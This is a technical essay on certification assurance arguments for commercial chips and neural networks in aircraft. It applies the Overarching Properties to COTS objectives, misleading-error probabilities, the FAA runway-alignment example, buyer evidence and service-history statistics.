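The framework's top claim is that the COTS component "operates demonstrably airworthy in its system context". The context for this claim is six general objectives that the Thales engineers had derived from the certification rules for all airborne electronic hardware.

Forsberg and colleagues first divide the claim into initial airworthiness (the component is fit for use when the authority approves it) and continuing airworthiness (it remains fit in service). They develop only the argument for initial airworthiness. This leaves out a large part of the problem for accelerators, because Daedalean's complaints about short product lives and unannounced driver changes mostly concern the years after approval.

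They then divide initial airworthiness between the component in isolation and the component integrated on its board or in its replaceable unit, because engineers can verify some behaviour only after integration. The three properties apply at both levels, which gives six sub-claims. The 2019 papers use an earlier name, Acceptability, for Innocuity.

| Property | Isolated component | Component integrated on its board |
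|---|---|---|
| Intent | The record of what the component should do is correct and complete | The record of what the component should do on the board is correct and complete |
| Correctness | The configured and installed component does what its record requires, under foreseeable conditions | The integrated component does what the board-level record requires, under foreseeable conditions |
| Innocuity | Parts of the component that its record does not require have no unacceptable safety impact | Parts of the integrated component that the board-level record does not require have no unacceptable safety impact |

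The argument for initial airworthiness succeeds only if all six sub-claims have convincing support. Each sub-claim gets a primary argument that it is true and a confidence argument that the remaining doubt about the primary argument is small enough. Hawkins and colleagues proposed separating safety arguments this way in 2011.

The primary argument for the Correctness of an isolated accelerator might use tests that compare the chip's results for each network layer with a reference calculation. The confidence argument would address possible flaws in those tests. For example, an independent engineer may have checked the reference calculation, and the applicant may have run the tests at the highest and lowest temperatures the chip will meet. Separating the two arguments lets a reviewer distinguish evidence about the chip from evidence about the quality of the testing.

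### Fitting an objective into the argument

The applicant connects each assurance objective to this structure in five steps:

1. Choose whether to demonstrate the objective on the isolated or the integrated component.
2. Assign it to one of the three properties.
3. Rewrite it as a conclusion that can be true or false.
4. Show in the primary argument that the conclusion holds.
5. Explain in the confidence argument how the applicant has reduced the uncertainty in the primary argument.

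Forsberg and colleagues demonstrate this with COTS-3, the objective for devices used outside the manufacturer's specification. They consider the component in isolation and assign the objective to Correctness. A temperature above the manufacturer's limit is a foreseeable operating condition if the applicant knows the equipment bay gets that hot.

COTS-3 is rewritten as two conclusions: that the device's reliability outside its limits has been sufficiently analysed, and that its technical suitability has been sufficiently investigated. The primary argument consists of a reliability analysis, calculations that justify the wider operating range, and a document on technical suitability. The confidence argument is that independent reviewers have checked all three.

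The example shows how to use the steps, but its conclusions are poorly chosen. Both are about the applicant's work, so they could be true even if the analysis found that the chip fails at 95 °C. A more useful conclusion would be about the chip, for instance that it computes correctly and reliably enough for this use at up to 95 °C. *Overarching Properties as means of compliance* (Daw, Beecher and colleagues, 2021) describes the underlying difficulty in an industrial case study, which is that engineers used to standards think in terms of activities and may have to learn to think in statements that are true or false.

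Independent review also resolves only part of the remaining doubt. A reviewer can find an error in the calculations, but the calculations don't show whether the next batch of chips will tolerate the same heat. Since large chips vary between specimens, the confidence argument for an accelerator would also need measurements on several specimens.

### Where the eight objectives fall

Forsberg and colleagues assigned all eight COTS objectives to the six sub-claims, using the authorities' 2018 draft:

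| Property | Isolated component | Component integrated on its board |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | COTS-1 (complexity); COTS-8 (altered critical settings) | COTS-7 (intended function and interfaces) |
| Correctness | COTS-2 (component management); COTS-3 (use outside the manufacturer's specification) | COTS-4 (microcode) |
| Innocuity | COTS-5 (known faults); COTS-6 (failure modes and common modes) | COTS-6 (failure modes and common modes) |

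Every sub-claim has at least one objective, and most of the objectives concern the isolated component. Some assignments are debatable. COTS-1 only classifies the device as simple or complex, which does not show that anyone has described its intended behaviour correctly. COTS-8 requires a verified remedy for altered settings. The need for a remedy could belong to Intent, but verifying it looks more like evidence of Correctness.

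An applicant would have to redo the assignment for the final text. COTS-7 now covers the definition of the device's use, tests of that use and, at levels A and B, the effect of unused functions, so it bears on all three properties. This helps the argument, because the 2019 assignment based the Correctness of the integrated component on microcode alone. For a runway detector, the 2019 assignment would not cover whether the accelerator, its driver and its memory together produce the right numbers on time.

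The eight objectives cover all six sub-claims, but a sub-claim can be false even if an objective covers it. Forsberg and colleagues reject the idea that this coverage makes the objectives sufficient. They recommend satisfying the eight first and then adding arguments for whatever is new in the technology. For machine learning, they add ML-OBJ-1.

### An objective for misleading errors

Forsberg and colleagues choose to demonstrate ML-OBJ-1, the objective on undetected misleading errors, at the level of the isolated component. But they assign the objective to the Innocuity of the integrated component, because something outside the device must catch the errors. The conclusion of their argument is that the applicant has quantified the probability of these errors and that the errors are appropriate to the function. The primary argument is statistical testing. They find the confidence argument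 "really hard to cope with" and suggest a diverse redundant architecture, with several channels that work in different ways.

The choice of the isolated component has to be a mistake, because it contradicts their own point that an applicant can't meet this objective for the component in isolation. Their other new example has the opposite contradiction. It deals with approximate computing, which trades accuracy for speed or lower energy use. Its objective is that the same input always gives the same result. They choose the integrated component but then assign the objective to the Intent of the isolated one, because the device itself must maintain integrity. They probably swapped the two levels by accident, and swapping them back makes both examples consistent.

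The integrated level also follows from what ML-OBJ-1 measures. The probability is a product of two factors:

Pr(undetected misleading error) = Pr(misleading error) × Pr(no detection, given a misleading error)

The probability of a misleading error depends on the network and the images it receives, while the probability of missing that error depends on the checks around the network. If the runway detector gives a misleading position for one image in 10,000 and other equipment catches nine out of ten of these errors, one image in 100,000 produces an undetected misleading error. Without the other equipment, that rate would be ten times higher.

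This also applies to a sealed smart camera. Its network is already trained, so a buyer could measure how often it errs on a particular set of images. But the buyer can't work out how many errors would go undetected in the aircraft without knowing what will check the camera's output. The objective also doesn't specify whether the probability is per image, per approach or per flight hour, and the safety assessment needs it per flight hour.

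### Which property does a misclassification violate?

Something outside the device has to catch the errors, which is a good reason for choosing the integrated component. But this does not explain why the objective belongs under Innocuity, which concerns parts of the product that the written record does not require. A detector that marks a frozen river as a runway seems to be doing a required task badly, which is a matter for Correctness.

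The answer depends on whether the record allows for mistakes. If it requires the detector to mark the runway and nothing else, marking the river violates Correctness, but so would any other error, and no realistic network could pass. A more useful record would set a limit, such as marking something other than the runway on no more than one approach in 100,000. Correctness then requires the detector's true error rate to be within that limit. Whether the limit is strict enough is a question of Intent, because the desired behaviour includes the constraints from the safety assessment.

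Innocuity is hard to apply to an ordinary misclassification because its definition refers to a *part* of the implementation. In conventional software, an engineer can point to an unused function and show that nothing can activate it. In a network, the same weights that mark the river as a runway also find real runways, so there is no separate part to examine.

Daw and Holloway similarly divide the problem of generalisation, which is how well a network performs on inputs it has not seen. The required performance on those inputs belongs to Intent, and validating it with test data belongs to Correctness. Innocuity covers how the system stays safe when it receives inputs outside the tested bounds. For the runway detector, such an input might be an image from an approach through volcanic ash, when no image in the test set shows any. The argument would then have to cover how the system detects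 that the view is unfamiliar and what it does next.

Daw and colleagues found that applicants have some freedom in choosing which property a behaviour falls under, because this depends on how they write the record. An applicant could therefore assign ML-OBJ-1 to Innocuity if the record does not mention errors. But this is a poor choice, because the applicant could then argue about harmful side effects without writing down how accurate the detector must be. It would be better to split the objective, with the acceptable probability under Intent, the measured probability under Correctness, and the response to unfamiliar conditions under Innocuity.

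### What redundancy contributes to the argument

The confidence argument for ML-OBJ-1 is meant to reduce doubt about the statistical tests. Forsberg and colleagues ask whether more testing would reduce that doubt and suggest a diverse redundant architecture that also uses timing to detect how objects change from one moment to the next. They leave the design to future research.

A second channel does not make the test result for the first more trustworthy. Suppose the detector made one misleading error per 10,000 test images, and a reviewer doubts this figure because few of the images show snow. Adding a second detector that uses radar would not add snowy images to the test set. To reduce the doubt, the applicant would need more images from snowy approaches, preferably collected by people who did not help train the detector.

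The radar changes the system that the claim is about. ML-OBJ-1 concerns *undetected* errors, so any equipment that detects errors affects the probability of undetected ones and belongs in the primary argument. The confidence argument then has to address more questions, including whether the two channels might fail in the same conditions.

Ye and Kelly's distinction between convergent and linked support helps in deciding what a protection contributes. In convergent support, each claim separately supports the whole objective, so together they strengthen the assurance. In linked support, each claim covers a different part of the objective, and the argument needs all of them. In their example of convergent support, the objective is that a database failure will not occur. The evidence that the database never fails in this way is weak, so they add a strong claim that the system will detect and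 handle the failure. But detecting a failure does not show that it will not occur. The objective would have to become that the failure will not cause harm, so here too the protection changes the claim.

Redundancy can still make an inaccurate test result less dangerous. Suppose the function tolerates one undetected misleading error per 100,000 images, and the second channel catches 99% of the detector's errors. If the detector's measured rate is one misleading error per 10,000 images, one image in a million would produce an undetected error. The detector's true error rate could be ten times the measured rate and the system would still meet its target. This margin disappears if the snow that causes the detector's errors also affects the second channel.

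The approximate-computing example also uses a protection as its confidence argument: a monitor that stores earlier inputs and results and raises an alarm if an identical input later gives a different result. This could work for a device that often receives the same data. A camera almost never produces the same image twice, so in a runway detector the monitor could almost never raise an alarm unless the system regularly replayed a stored image.

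### How much argument is enough?

Forsberg and colleagues admit that the hard part is knowing when the arguments are sufficient. The working group behind the properties had the same difficulty. According to Daw and Holloway, it spent most of 2017 and 2018 trying to write criteria for judging whether a product has the properties. Case studies then revealed deficiencies in such criteria, and the group published the properties without any criteria.

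Rushby writes that there is no satisfactory or generally agreed way to assess inductive arguments. One approach is to calculate the probability of the top claim from the probability of each piece of evidence. However, credible probabilities for the evidence are often very difficult to find, and the calculation ignores the reasons that connect the evidence to the claim.

He suggests using inductive judgment only where a claim rests directly on evidence. Reviewers would weigh that evidence and decide whether it passes a threshold, which could be higher for more critical systems. All the steps above would have to be deductive, so that the top claim must be true if the sub-claims are. In the timing example, reviewers would judge whether the measurements justify the limit of 40 milliseconds, and the rest of the argument would be simple addition.

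This would make reviews more manageable, though someone still has to choose the threshold, and Rushby isn't sure that the proposal is feasible. It also conflicts with the framework of Forsberg and colleagues, which divides each sub-claim in the upper steps into a primary and a confidence argument. Rushby would not allow claims in those steps that only add confidence, because without a clear criterion people are tempted to include them just in case. Forsberg and colleagues have not varied the argument by assurance level. They expect that doing so would mainly affect the confidence arguments and that applicants would have to agree the details with the authority.

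Rushby answers critics that existing standards contain the same uncertainties, but nobody sees them because the standards don't state their argument. This is fair, although the standards have a record that no new argument can match. When he wrote in 2015, investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, as distinct from faulty requirements for the software. That record is a reason to trust DO-178C even without a written rationale, but it provides little evidence about neural networks, which DO-178C was not written for.

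A written argument may also be persuasive without being sound. Rushby is concerned about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that supports a belief instead of information that could refute it. An applicant who has spent years on a runway detector wants to believe in it, and a well-organised case can lead a reviewer to believe in it too.

Rushby's remedy is to search deliberately for defeaters, which are reasons why a step in the argument might fail. For the runway detector, a reviewer could ask whether the test images show the same airports as the training images, or whether the monitor depends on the same camera as the network. The applicant must then answer each challenge. This works best with several reviewers with different points of view, and Rushby's largest concern is that an argument written for one product will have few such reviewers. He therefore recommends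 that most applicants adapt templates that a wider community has examined.

### Are the properties too abstract?

Some critics consider the Overarching Properties too general to be practical. Daw and Holloway reply that this generality lets the properties fit technologies the standards don't cover, and they list 14 case studies. Six are about conventional software, three about software development tools, and five about systems with AI, including one that uses camera images to guide landings. Daw and Holloway conclude that real and realistic projects are using the properties successfully.

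The list shows that engineers can write such arguments, but it falls far short of showing that authorities will approve products based on them. In one study of a neural network that monitors battery health in an aircraft's power supply, researchers established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because they could not show that their data were representative. Daw and Holloway reasonably count this as a success in diagnosis, since an applicant can see from a gap in the argument what evidence is missing. The result would not have been enough to approve the monitor, because the argument needs all three properties. Daw and Holloway also have an interest in the outcome, since Holloway wrote the defining memorandum and Daw has led several of the studies.

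The case closest to approval seems to be QGen, a code generator. In 2021, Daw and colleagues reported that Collins Aerospace and the software company AdaCore were using the properties to qualify it at the strictest level for tools, with FAA oversight. A code generator has a precise specification, so even qualifying QGen would not settle how to argue for a network that learned from photographs.

### Can authorities judge the arguments consistently?

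The existing standards fix the objectives, and the applicant negotiates how to meet them. With the Overarching Properties, as Daw and Holloway explain, the applicant must also propose and justify the objectives. Two companies could submit completely different arguments for similar runway detectors, and two reviewers could reach different verdicts on the same argument.

Certification authorities have raised this concern, and Daw and colleagues propose several ways to address it:

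- Applicants write their arguments in a common structured notation, so that reviewers can find each claim, its premises and the definitions of its terms.
- Authorities build up a library of approved argument patterns.
- Applicants use the properties only for the parts of a system that the standards handle badly, and follow the standards elsewhere.
- The applicant and the authority agree on the argument at the planning stage. The authority raises its objections then, and examines the completed argument with its evidence at the end.

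Arguing from properties was tried on software that predicts a drone's movements so that the drone can avoid collisions. Like a neural network, the software has many internal values that no requirement mentions. The argument for its accuracy compares its predictions with those of a larger model that experts have already validated. If a prediction falls outside a conservative margin, the applicant has to show that the drone can still fly safely with it. A runway detector has no trusted reference model, so people have to label the images, and the applicant has to justify those labels too.

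Approved patterns would help reviewers but also bring back some of the checklist that the properties were meant to replace. Daw and Holloway expect such patterns only after a technology has matured. Until then, they want people to construct the arguments by hand, because applicants and authorities have yet to learn what good reasoning about the technology looks like.

Forsberg and colleagues' framework is a sensible compromise for COTS hardware. It keeps the eight COTS objectives, which every authority already knows, and requires new reasoning only for what they don't cover. Reviewers could compare how two applicants handled COTS-5 and concentrate their effort on ML-OBJ-1.

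### Standing with the FAA

The FAA has paid for much of the work on the Overarching Properties, and for part of the work on Wasson and Holloway's guide to writing and judging the arguments, *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (2022). However, it does not appear to have adopted the properties as a recognised means of compliance. Holloway's 2019 memorandum states that it is not official guidance. In 2021, Daw and colleagues hoped that the FAA might eventually issue an advisory circular accepting the properties for software, and later for systems and hardware. In its slides, NASA (2022) put a question mark beside the date for actual use.

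The position had not visibly changed by September 2025, when Daw and Holloway presented their reply to critics at a conference in Montreal. They acknowledge FAA sponsorship but state that nothing in the paper represents the FAA's official views. A year later, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no documents. This is weak evidence, since the FAA could be preparing a circular elsewhere.

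An applicant can still propose the properties as an alternative means of compliance, but has to persuade the authority on each project. Using them as Forsberg and colleagues do for the eight objectives is easier, because the applicant still satisfies the published guidance and uses the properties only to explain why the evidence is enough. There is no published guidance for ML-OBJ-1, so the applicant and the authority would have to agree on the objective itself, including the acceptable probability of error.

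## An argument worked through for a neural network

In July 2026, the FAA published a worked example of a property-based argument for a neural network whose failure could be catastrophic. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway after touchdown. The paper sets out what an applicant would have to show about the system's network under each of the three Overarching Properties. Its authors all work for GE companies, and the FAA sponsored the research, but the report is not FAA policy.

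### The runway-alignment system

After touchdown, an aircraft has to come to a controlled stop with its nose pointing along the runway. The imagined system could do this for incapacitated pilots, like those of Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005. It exists only as a design, with four kinds of component:

- Three cameras, on the nose, the left wing and the right wing, photograph the runway and convert each picture to the form the network needs.
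- Three perception units, one for each camera, each contain an input filter and a trained network. The filter rejects images that are too unlike the training data. The network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line, *d*, and the angle between the aircraft and the centre line, *θ*.
- A flight management system uses the three pairs of estimates to choose a steering correction.
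- An autopilot carries out the correction.

In one scenario a person can override the autopilot, and in the other nobody can. Paul and colleagues consider a failure potentially catastrophic in both, so they assume design assurance level A. They then trace the failure conditions from the whole system down to a single network:

| Part of the system | No output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of steering | Incorrect steering |
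| The three perception units together | No correction data from any unit | Hazardously misleading correction data |
| A single network | The filter rejects an unfamiliar image, so the network produces nothing | Slight noise, tilt or stretching in the image leads to a wrong estimate |

These are examples, and the authors state that there are other failure conditions they have not identified.

### A small network trained in a simulator

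GE chose a network that other researchers had trained and published, together with the data, which are available from Stanford University. All the images come from the flight simulator X-Plane 11. A simulated Cessna 208B moved along one runway at Grant County International Airport while a camera on its right wing took a picture every second, in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and under an overcast sky.

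The network's creators wanted to analyse it with a formal verification tool, so they kept it very simple. They cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, shrank each picture to 128 by 256 grey pixels, and divided it into 128 square boxes. For each box they kept one number, the average of its 16 brightest pixels. They then shifted all the numbers so that their average was 0.5. The network therefore receives an image of only 8 by 16 pixels. If its first layer of 128 neurons simply holds these pixels, the layers that follow, with 16, 8, 8 and 2 neurons, have

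(128 × 16) + (16 × 8) + (8 × 8) + (8 × 2) = 2,256 weights.

The creators trained one network for each of the four lighting conditions and a fifth on all four. GE's argument uses the fifth, which was trained on 179,327 images and tested on 26,396. The table gives each network's loss on the test images (lower is better), which is a combined mean squared error for the two outputs.

| Trained on | Tested on morning | Tested on afternoon | Tested on overcast | Tested on night |
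|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The network trained on all four conditions does better at night than the night specialist, but its loss at night is still four to six times its loss in other light. It had trained on every condition in the test, so these results are weaker evidence that it generalises across lighting conditions than Paul and colleagues take them to be. The table does show the effect of unfamiliar light on the networks trained only on daytime images, whose losses rose to between 69 and 103 at night.

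The loss is also hard to translate into a risk to the aircraft, because it combines a distance with an angle. If it is a plain sum of squared errors in metres and degrees, a loss of 15.7 could mean a typical position error of about 4 metres with a perfect heading, or a typical heading error of about 4 degrees with a perfect position. Because the loss is an average, it also doesn't show how large the errors are on the worst images, which matter most for a catastrophic failure.

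The images don't match the planned system either. They all come from the right wing, and the centre line appears in a different place when viewed from the nose or the left wing. The other two perception units would need their own training images, and the report describes none.

### What each property requires of the network

The arguments are general, and apply to any component that consists of an input filter and a trained network. Each argument rests on several premises. Applicants can choose how to support the premises, but they must support all of them. In substance, the premises are:

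- Intent: The requirements on the component are correct, complete and verifiable. The development data suit the foreseeable operating conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect samples. The component does not use the network outside the scope of the behaviour that the stakeholders want.
- Correctness: The training process and the data for the final check meet the conditions set for them. Both the trained network and its implementation on the target hardware satisfy the requirements when engineers test them with those data.
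- Innocuity: A safety assessment has identified every failure condition of the component. Requirements on the component, or on the equipment that receives its output, mitigate each one.

Training data come under Intent because they serve the same purpose as low-level requirements, which specify in detail what the code must do. Suppose an image shows the aircraft three metres left of the centre line but is labelled as three metres right. The network will learn to steer the wrong way in such a position. Training has worked as designed, but the data specify unwanted behaviour.

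Several premises depend on the foreseeable operating conditions. Paul and colleagues expect the customer, the authority, and the safety, system and AI engineers to agree on a description of these conditions at several levels of detail. The report gives no such description for the runway system. An applicant therefore couldn't yet decide whether four kinds of lighting on one dry, simulated runway are enough, or whether the data also need rain, snow, worn paint and other airports.

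Applicants would also have to adapt the premises to each product. *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (Späth, Varchev and colleagues, 2025) presents arguments for three machine-learning systems. The arguments share some elements, but their strategies differ depending on the technology and its use.

### Showing Innocuity without tracing the weights

Because a network has no separate parts to trace to requirements, Paul and colleagues base the Innocuity argument on what the whole component can do wrong. They define a failure condition as any behaviour of the component that could contribute to an unacceptable impact. This includes a wrong estimate from an ordinary image that the network had not seen before, which they consider acceptable behaviour for a network but a possible danger to the aircraft. The argument is then a proof by contradiction:

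1. Suppose some part of the network could make the aircraft leave the runway.
2. The behaviour that causes this is a failure condition, by definition.
3. The safety assessment has identified every failure condition, including this one.
4. A requirement on the component or on the downstream equipment mitigates it.
5. The component and the downstream equipment satisfy their requirements, so the aircraft stays on the runway. This contradicts the supposition.

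An earlier version of the argument, in *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023), relied only on requirements for the component itself, not on the downstream equipment. The runway system showed that this was not enough, because a perception unit has no information beyond its training data and usually cannot detect errors in its own estimate. The flight management system can at least compare that estimate with two others.

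The proof is logically sound, but it relies heavily on step 3. The paper concedes that it is hard to prove mathematically that an assessment has found every failure condition of a real-world system.

More specific failure conditions are easier to mitigate but harder to list completely. An applicant could complete the list with the single entry "the network gives a wrong heading", which covers every cause. But the applicant would then have to mitigate every wrong heading, even when all three networks make the same error. A more specific list might include shadows across the centre line, tyre marks and wet paint. The applicant could address each of these, for example with more training images of that kind, but nobody can know when the list is finished.

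### Separate data for developers and examiners

Paul and colleagues divide the work into two activities. Development covers everything needed to produce the network, including the developers' own tests. Qualification is the final check for approval. The two activities must use separate datasets, although the datasets will be statistically similar because both have to reflect the same operating conditions.

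The separation keeps both developers and examiners from skewing the check. Developers who know the qualification images may produce a network that performs well only on those images. Seeing the development data may bias the examiners towards passing or failing the network. The risk would disappear only if the qualification data covered the operating conditions completely, which is impossible when light, position and angle vary continuously.

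By this standard, the 26,396 test images are development data. The network's creators made them along with the training images, on the same simulated runway, and published both. The report describes no separate qualification set. The losses in the table therefore can't support the premises for Correctness, which require a check on data that the developers never had.

An applicant could create a proper qualification set by asking an independent team to photograph real runways from all three camera positions. The team would also have to record the true distance and angle for every picture, for instance with precise satellite positioning, so that the applicant could measure the error in the network's estimates.

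### Requirements that leave out the position

The report lists four requirements for the runway system:

- The perception unit computes the angle between the aircraft's centre line and the runway's centre line during approach and landing.
- The network computes the same angle when it receives a filtered image.
- The training data include augmentation, meaning altered copies of images, that covers all known non-adversarial variations that can affect the output in the foreseeable operating conditions.
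- The flight management system announces a failure when the inputs from all three units disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

No requirement makes the perception unit or the network compute *d*, the distance from the centre line. This is a serious omission, because an aircraft rolling parallel to the centre line has a heading angle of zero even if its wheels are at the edge of the runway. A network that computed only the angle would satisfy the first two requirements. An applicant could not claim that these requirements are complete, so the argument for Intent would fail.

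The requirements also do not limit the error in the angle or define how far apart two estimates must be to disagree. Without an error limit, engineers cannot use "computes the angle" to distinguish acceptable networks from unacceptable ones, because every network would pass if any error were allowed and none could meet a demand for the exact angle. The earlier report was more precise, requiring its battery monitor to call for maintenance when the battery's health fell below 70%, with a tolerance of 1% either way. For the runway system, engineers could derive a tolerance from the width of the runway, the speed of the aircraft and the time it takes to correct its path. They would also need to state how often the network may exceed that tolerance.

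The word "approach" is another problem. In the report's own table of flight phases, the approach ends when the landing flare begins, while the aircraft is still in the air. The data contain only images taken from an aircraft on the ground, and the design uses the network only after touchdown, so either the requirement is too broad or the data are too narrow.

The requirement on augmentation is meant to reduce the network's sensitivity to noise, tilt and stretching. But it covers only the training data, so the developers could satisfy it and still produce a network that fails on tilted images. They would get better evidence by tilting each qualification image by a few degrees and measuring how much the estimates change. Paul and colleagues call the augmentation requirement notional and leave its quality outside their scope. That is reasonable for an illustration, but the example therefore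 doesn't show that anyone can write adequate requirements for such a network.

### Premises without evidence

The report states the argument's premises but does not collect the evidence needed for an actual approval. It encodes the design, the failure conditions and the requirements in a formal language so that software can assemble an assurance case once evidence is available. The example was chosen by scoring four candidate systems on nine criteria, with the maturity of existing verification evidence given a weight of zero.

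Several of the questions they leave for future work are about how to produce this evidence:

- How should engineers define an abnormal image, so that they can design the input filter? The premise about the network's scope depends on this.
- How can they test whether a dataset represents complex operating conditions? The premises about development and qualification data both need an answer.
- How can they quantify a network's probability of failure, as they do for a sensor? The safety assessment needs this figure.
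- How can equipment reliably detect a network's failures in operation? Mitigation by downstream equipment depends on it.

Before an applicant could complete the argument, engineers would therefore have to agree on a method for some of its premises. An authority can still use the premises to ask about the data, the filter and the downstream equipment before an applicant invests in testing.

### Hardware under the hybrid scheme

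The argument covers only the filter and the network. Paul and colleagues assume a hybrid scheme in which the surrounding software and hardware, including the software that prepares the images, follow the existing standards DO-178C, DO-254 and ARP4754 or have their own property-based arguments. The preparation software has to treat images in exactly the same way during development, qualification and operation, because results from the final check may no longer hold if a later camera update sharpens or brightens the pictures.

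Leaving the hardware to existing standards works well for this network because it needs only about 2,300 multiplications per image, which an ordinary, well-documented processor can do easily. Daedalean's products, by comparison, needed trillions of operations per second for each camera. A network that recognises obstacles in full-size pictures would probably need an accelerator, for which this approach leaves several questions open.

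One question is whether the hardware evidence exists. Applying the existing guidance to a commercial accelerator brings back the eight COTS objectives and the vendor secrecy that Daedalean encountered. The hybrid scheme doesn't fill this gap, because the property-based argument assumes that someone else has dealt with the hardware.

It is also unclear whether the vendor's libraries count as part of the network's implementation, which engineers could check with the qualification images, or as conventional software, which needs the full DO-178C records. Paul and colleagues want engineers to check the network after training and optimisation, and again on the target platform or a suitable proxy. Running the images on the real accelerator would reveal a library that consistently computes a layer wrongly. It could easily miss a fault that appears only at high temperature or only in some individual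 chips, and tests on a proxy could miss even more faults.

Hardware faults can also look like network errors. A flipped bit in a stored weight might shift every heading by two degrees, and the result would still look plausible. None of the report's examples of network failures has this cause. The people assessing the network therefore need the list of chip failure modes from COTS-6. Without it, they and the people assessing the chip could each assume that the other team has dealt with corrupted weights. In 2023, Paul and colleagues warned that some standard must cover the integration of components under different schemes, and thought that the traditional standards probably could. That is optimistic for an accelerator with secret microcode, though plausible for an ordinary processor.

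### The earlier study at level D

The 2023 report was about a much less critical system, a backup battery that powers the flight recorder for ten minutes if the aircraft's supply fails. Two networks estimated the battery's charge and its long-term health. The worst failure was minor, so level D applied. Paul and colleagues wrote eleven premises but dropped two for this system: that the development data contain no malicious inputs, and that the developers trained the network on the intended data. They reasoned that training data are like low-level requirements, which normally don't have to be reviewed for level D software. For the other premises, they proposed document reviews and black-box tests of the networks, but they provided no evidence for some of the goals in their assurance case.

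### Which premises a buyer could support

The two premises dropped at level D both concern how the network was made, and they are the hardest for a buyer to support. An applicant at level D might therefore be able to use a bought network even if the seller withheld the training data. Level A requires both premises. GE was in the best position a buyer can have, since it got the network from outside but could inspect all the data. Neither report considers a buyer who can't inspect the data.

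The table applies the 2026 premises to such a buyer and to the buyer of a sealed product, such as a smart camera that outputs *d* and *θ*.

| Premise | Bought network without its training data | Sealed product |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements are correct, complete and verifiable | Yes, if they concern the network's behaviour and not its training | Yes, if they concern the product's output |
| Development data suit the operating conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect samples | No | No |
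| The component keeps the network within its scope | Partly: the buyer can add a filter but doesn't know what the training covered | No filter possible inside the product; the buyer can only restrict when and where to use it |
| The training process met its conditions | No | No |
| Qualification data represent the operating conditions and are separate from development data | Yes, with newly collected images | Yes, with newly collected scenes |
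| The trained network satisfies its requirements | Yes, by testing | Only as part of the whole product |
| The implementation satisfies its requirements | Yes, by testing on the target hardware | Yes, by testing the finished product |
| The safety assessment has identified every failure condition | In general terms, such as "wrong heading"; specific causes are harder to find | Only as missing, late or wrong outputs |
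| Requirements mitigate every failure condition | Mostly through downstream equipment, unless the buyer can retrain the network | Only through downstream equipment |

The buyer can ensure that its test pictures are not in the training set by using only pictures taken after the seller froze the weights. The buyer should also photograph runways that are unlikely to appear in the training data, because a new picture of a familiar runway is an easy test.

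The buyer could also replace the premise about the network's scope. The filter is meant to block images on which the network is unreliable. A buyer who doesn't know what the network was trained on could design the filter to accept only images similar to those on which the network has passed its tests. Similarity to these images is arguably more direct evidence of reliability than similarity to the training data. The buyer would still need a good way to measure similarity between images, which GE left as an open question. The buyer cannot insert such a filter into a smart camera, and could only limit the conditions in which the camera is used, for example by approving it only for certain runways in daylight.

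Testing is a poor substitute for the premise about malicious or incorrect samples. Paul and colleagues included it because good results on qualification data do not show everything a network has learned. Someone could add training images that have a small yellow square beside the runway and are all labelled "on the centre line". The network would then report that the aircraft is centred whenever such a square appears. The buyer's images would almost certainly not include one, so the network could pass every test. More pictures of ordinary runways would not help, because the buyer doesn't know what to look for.

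At level A, a buyer without the training data would therefore lack support for at least one premise of Intent and one of Correctness, and the argument needs all three properties. Direct evidence for these premises can come only from the seller's records of what data it collected, who labelled them and how it trained the network.

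## Records from the supplier and from earlier use

A supplier may hold evidence that an applicant cannot produce, such as a list of the faults found in a chip or the names of the people who labelled the training images. Other customers' experience with the same part can also provide evidence. Both kinds are more useful the more closely the earlier use resembles the use in the aircraft.

### What a long service history can establish

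DO-254 suggests service experience as one kind of additional evidence for levels A and B. In its former memorandum SWCEH-001, EASA asked applicants to document how long a commercial microcontroller had been in use and how often its maker had changed it. For those two levels, EASA also set a minimum amount of service to keep very new designs out of aircraft.

The reasoning is statistical. Suppose a chip makes dangerous errors at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it makes none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). If users have seen no errors, an engineer can reject, with 95% confidence, any rate for which this probability is below 5%. The remaining rates satisfy, approximately,

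λ ≤ 3 / *T*

A million graphics cards that had each run for 3,000 hours without an error would add up to three billion hours, enough to support a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. This holds only if users notice and report every error, and if the cards do the same work as the chip in the aircraft. Let *p* be the fraction of errors that users report, and *q* the fraction of operating time that resembles the use in the aircraft. The bound becomes

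λ ≤ 3 / (*p* × *q* × *T*)

Suppose only 1% of the hours resemble the aircraft's use, and users report only one error in 1,000 because someone who sees a wrong pixel for a sixtieth of a second does nothing about it. The same three billion hours then support a claimed rate no lower than 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is ten times too high even for a major failure condition. These two fractions are invented, but an applicant would have to justify real ones.

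A neural network makes *q* smaller. Drawing a picture and running a network use different parts of a GPU, and some chips have special units for multiplying tables of numbers that graphics work may use little or not at all. An office computer's graphics chip is also idle most of the day, while a runway detector processes every camera image for as long as it is switched on. The network also runs through a different vendor library, so years of experience with a graphics driver provide little evidence about the routines that compute the network's layers.

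Service in data centres is more relevant because accelerators do run neural networks there. But data centres may use different chip models, with better cooling and newer libraries, and users who get an odd answer from a chatbot will rarely suspect the chip. So *q* would rise, but *p* might stay very small.

Lists of known faults (errata), which COTS-5 requires the applicant to assess, are a better guide to a design's maturity. If the maker of a widely used chip keeps looking for faults and finds fewer each year, the design is probably stable. Fewer new entries could also mean that the maker has lost interest in an old product, so the applicant needs both the list and the maker's policy for publishing faults.

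### The place of these records in an argument

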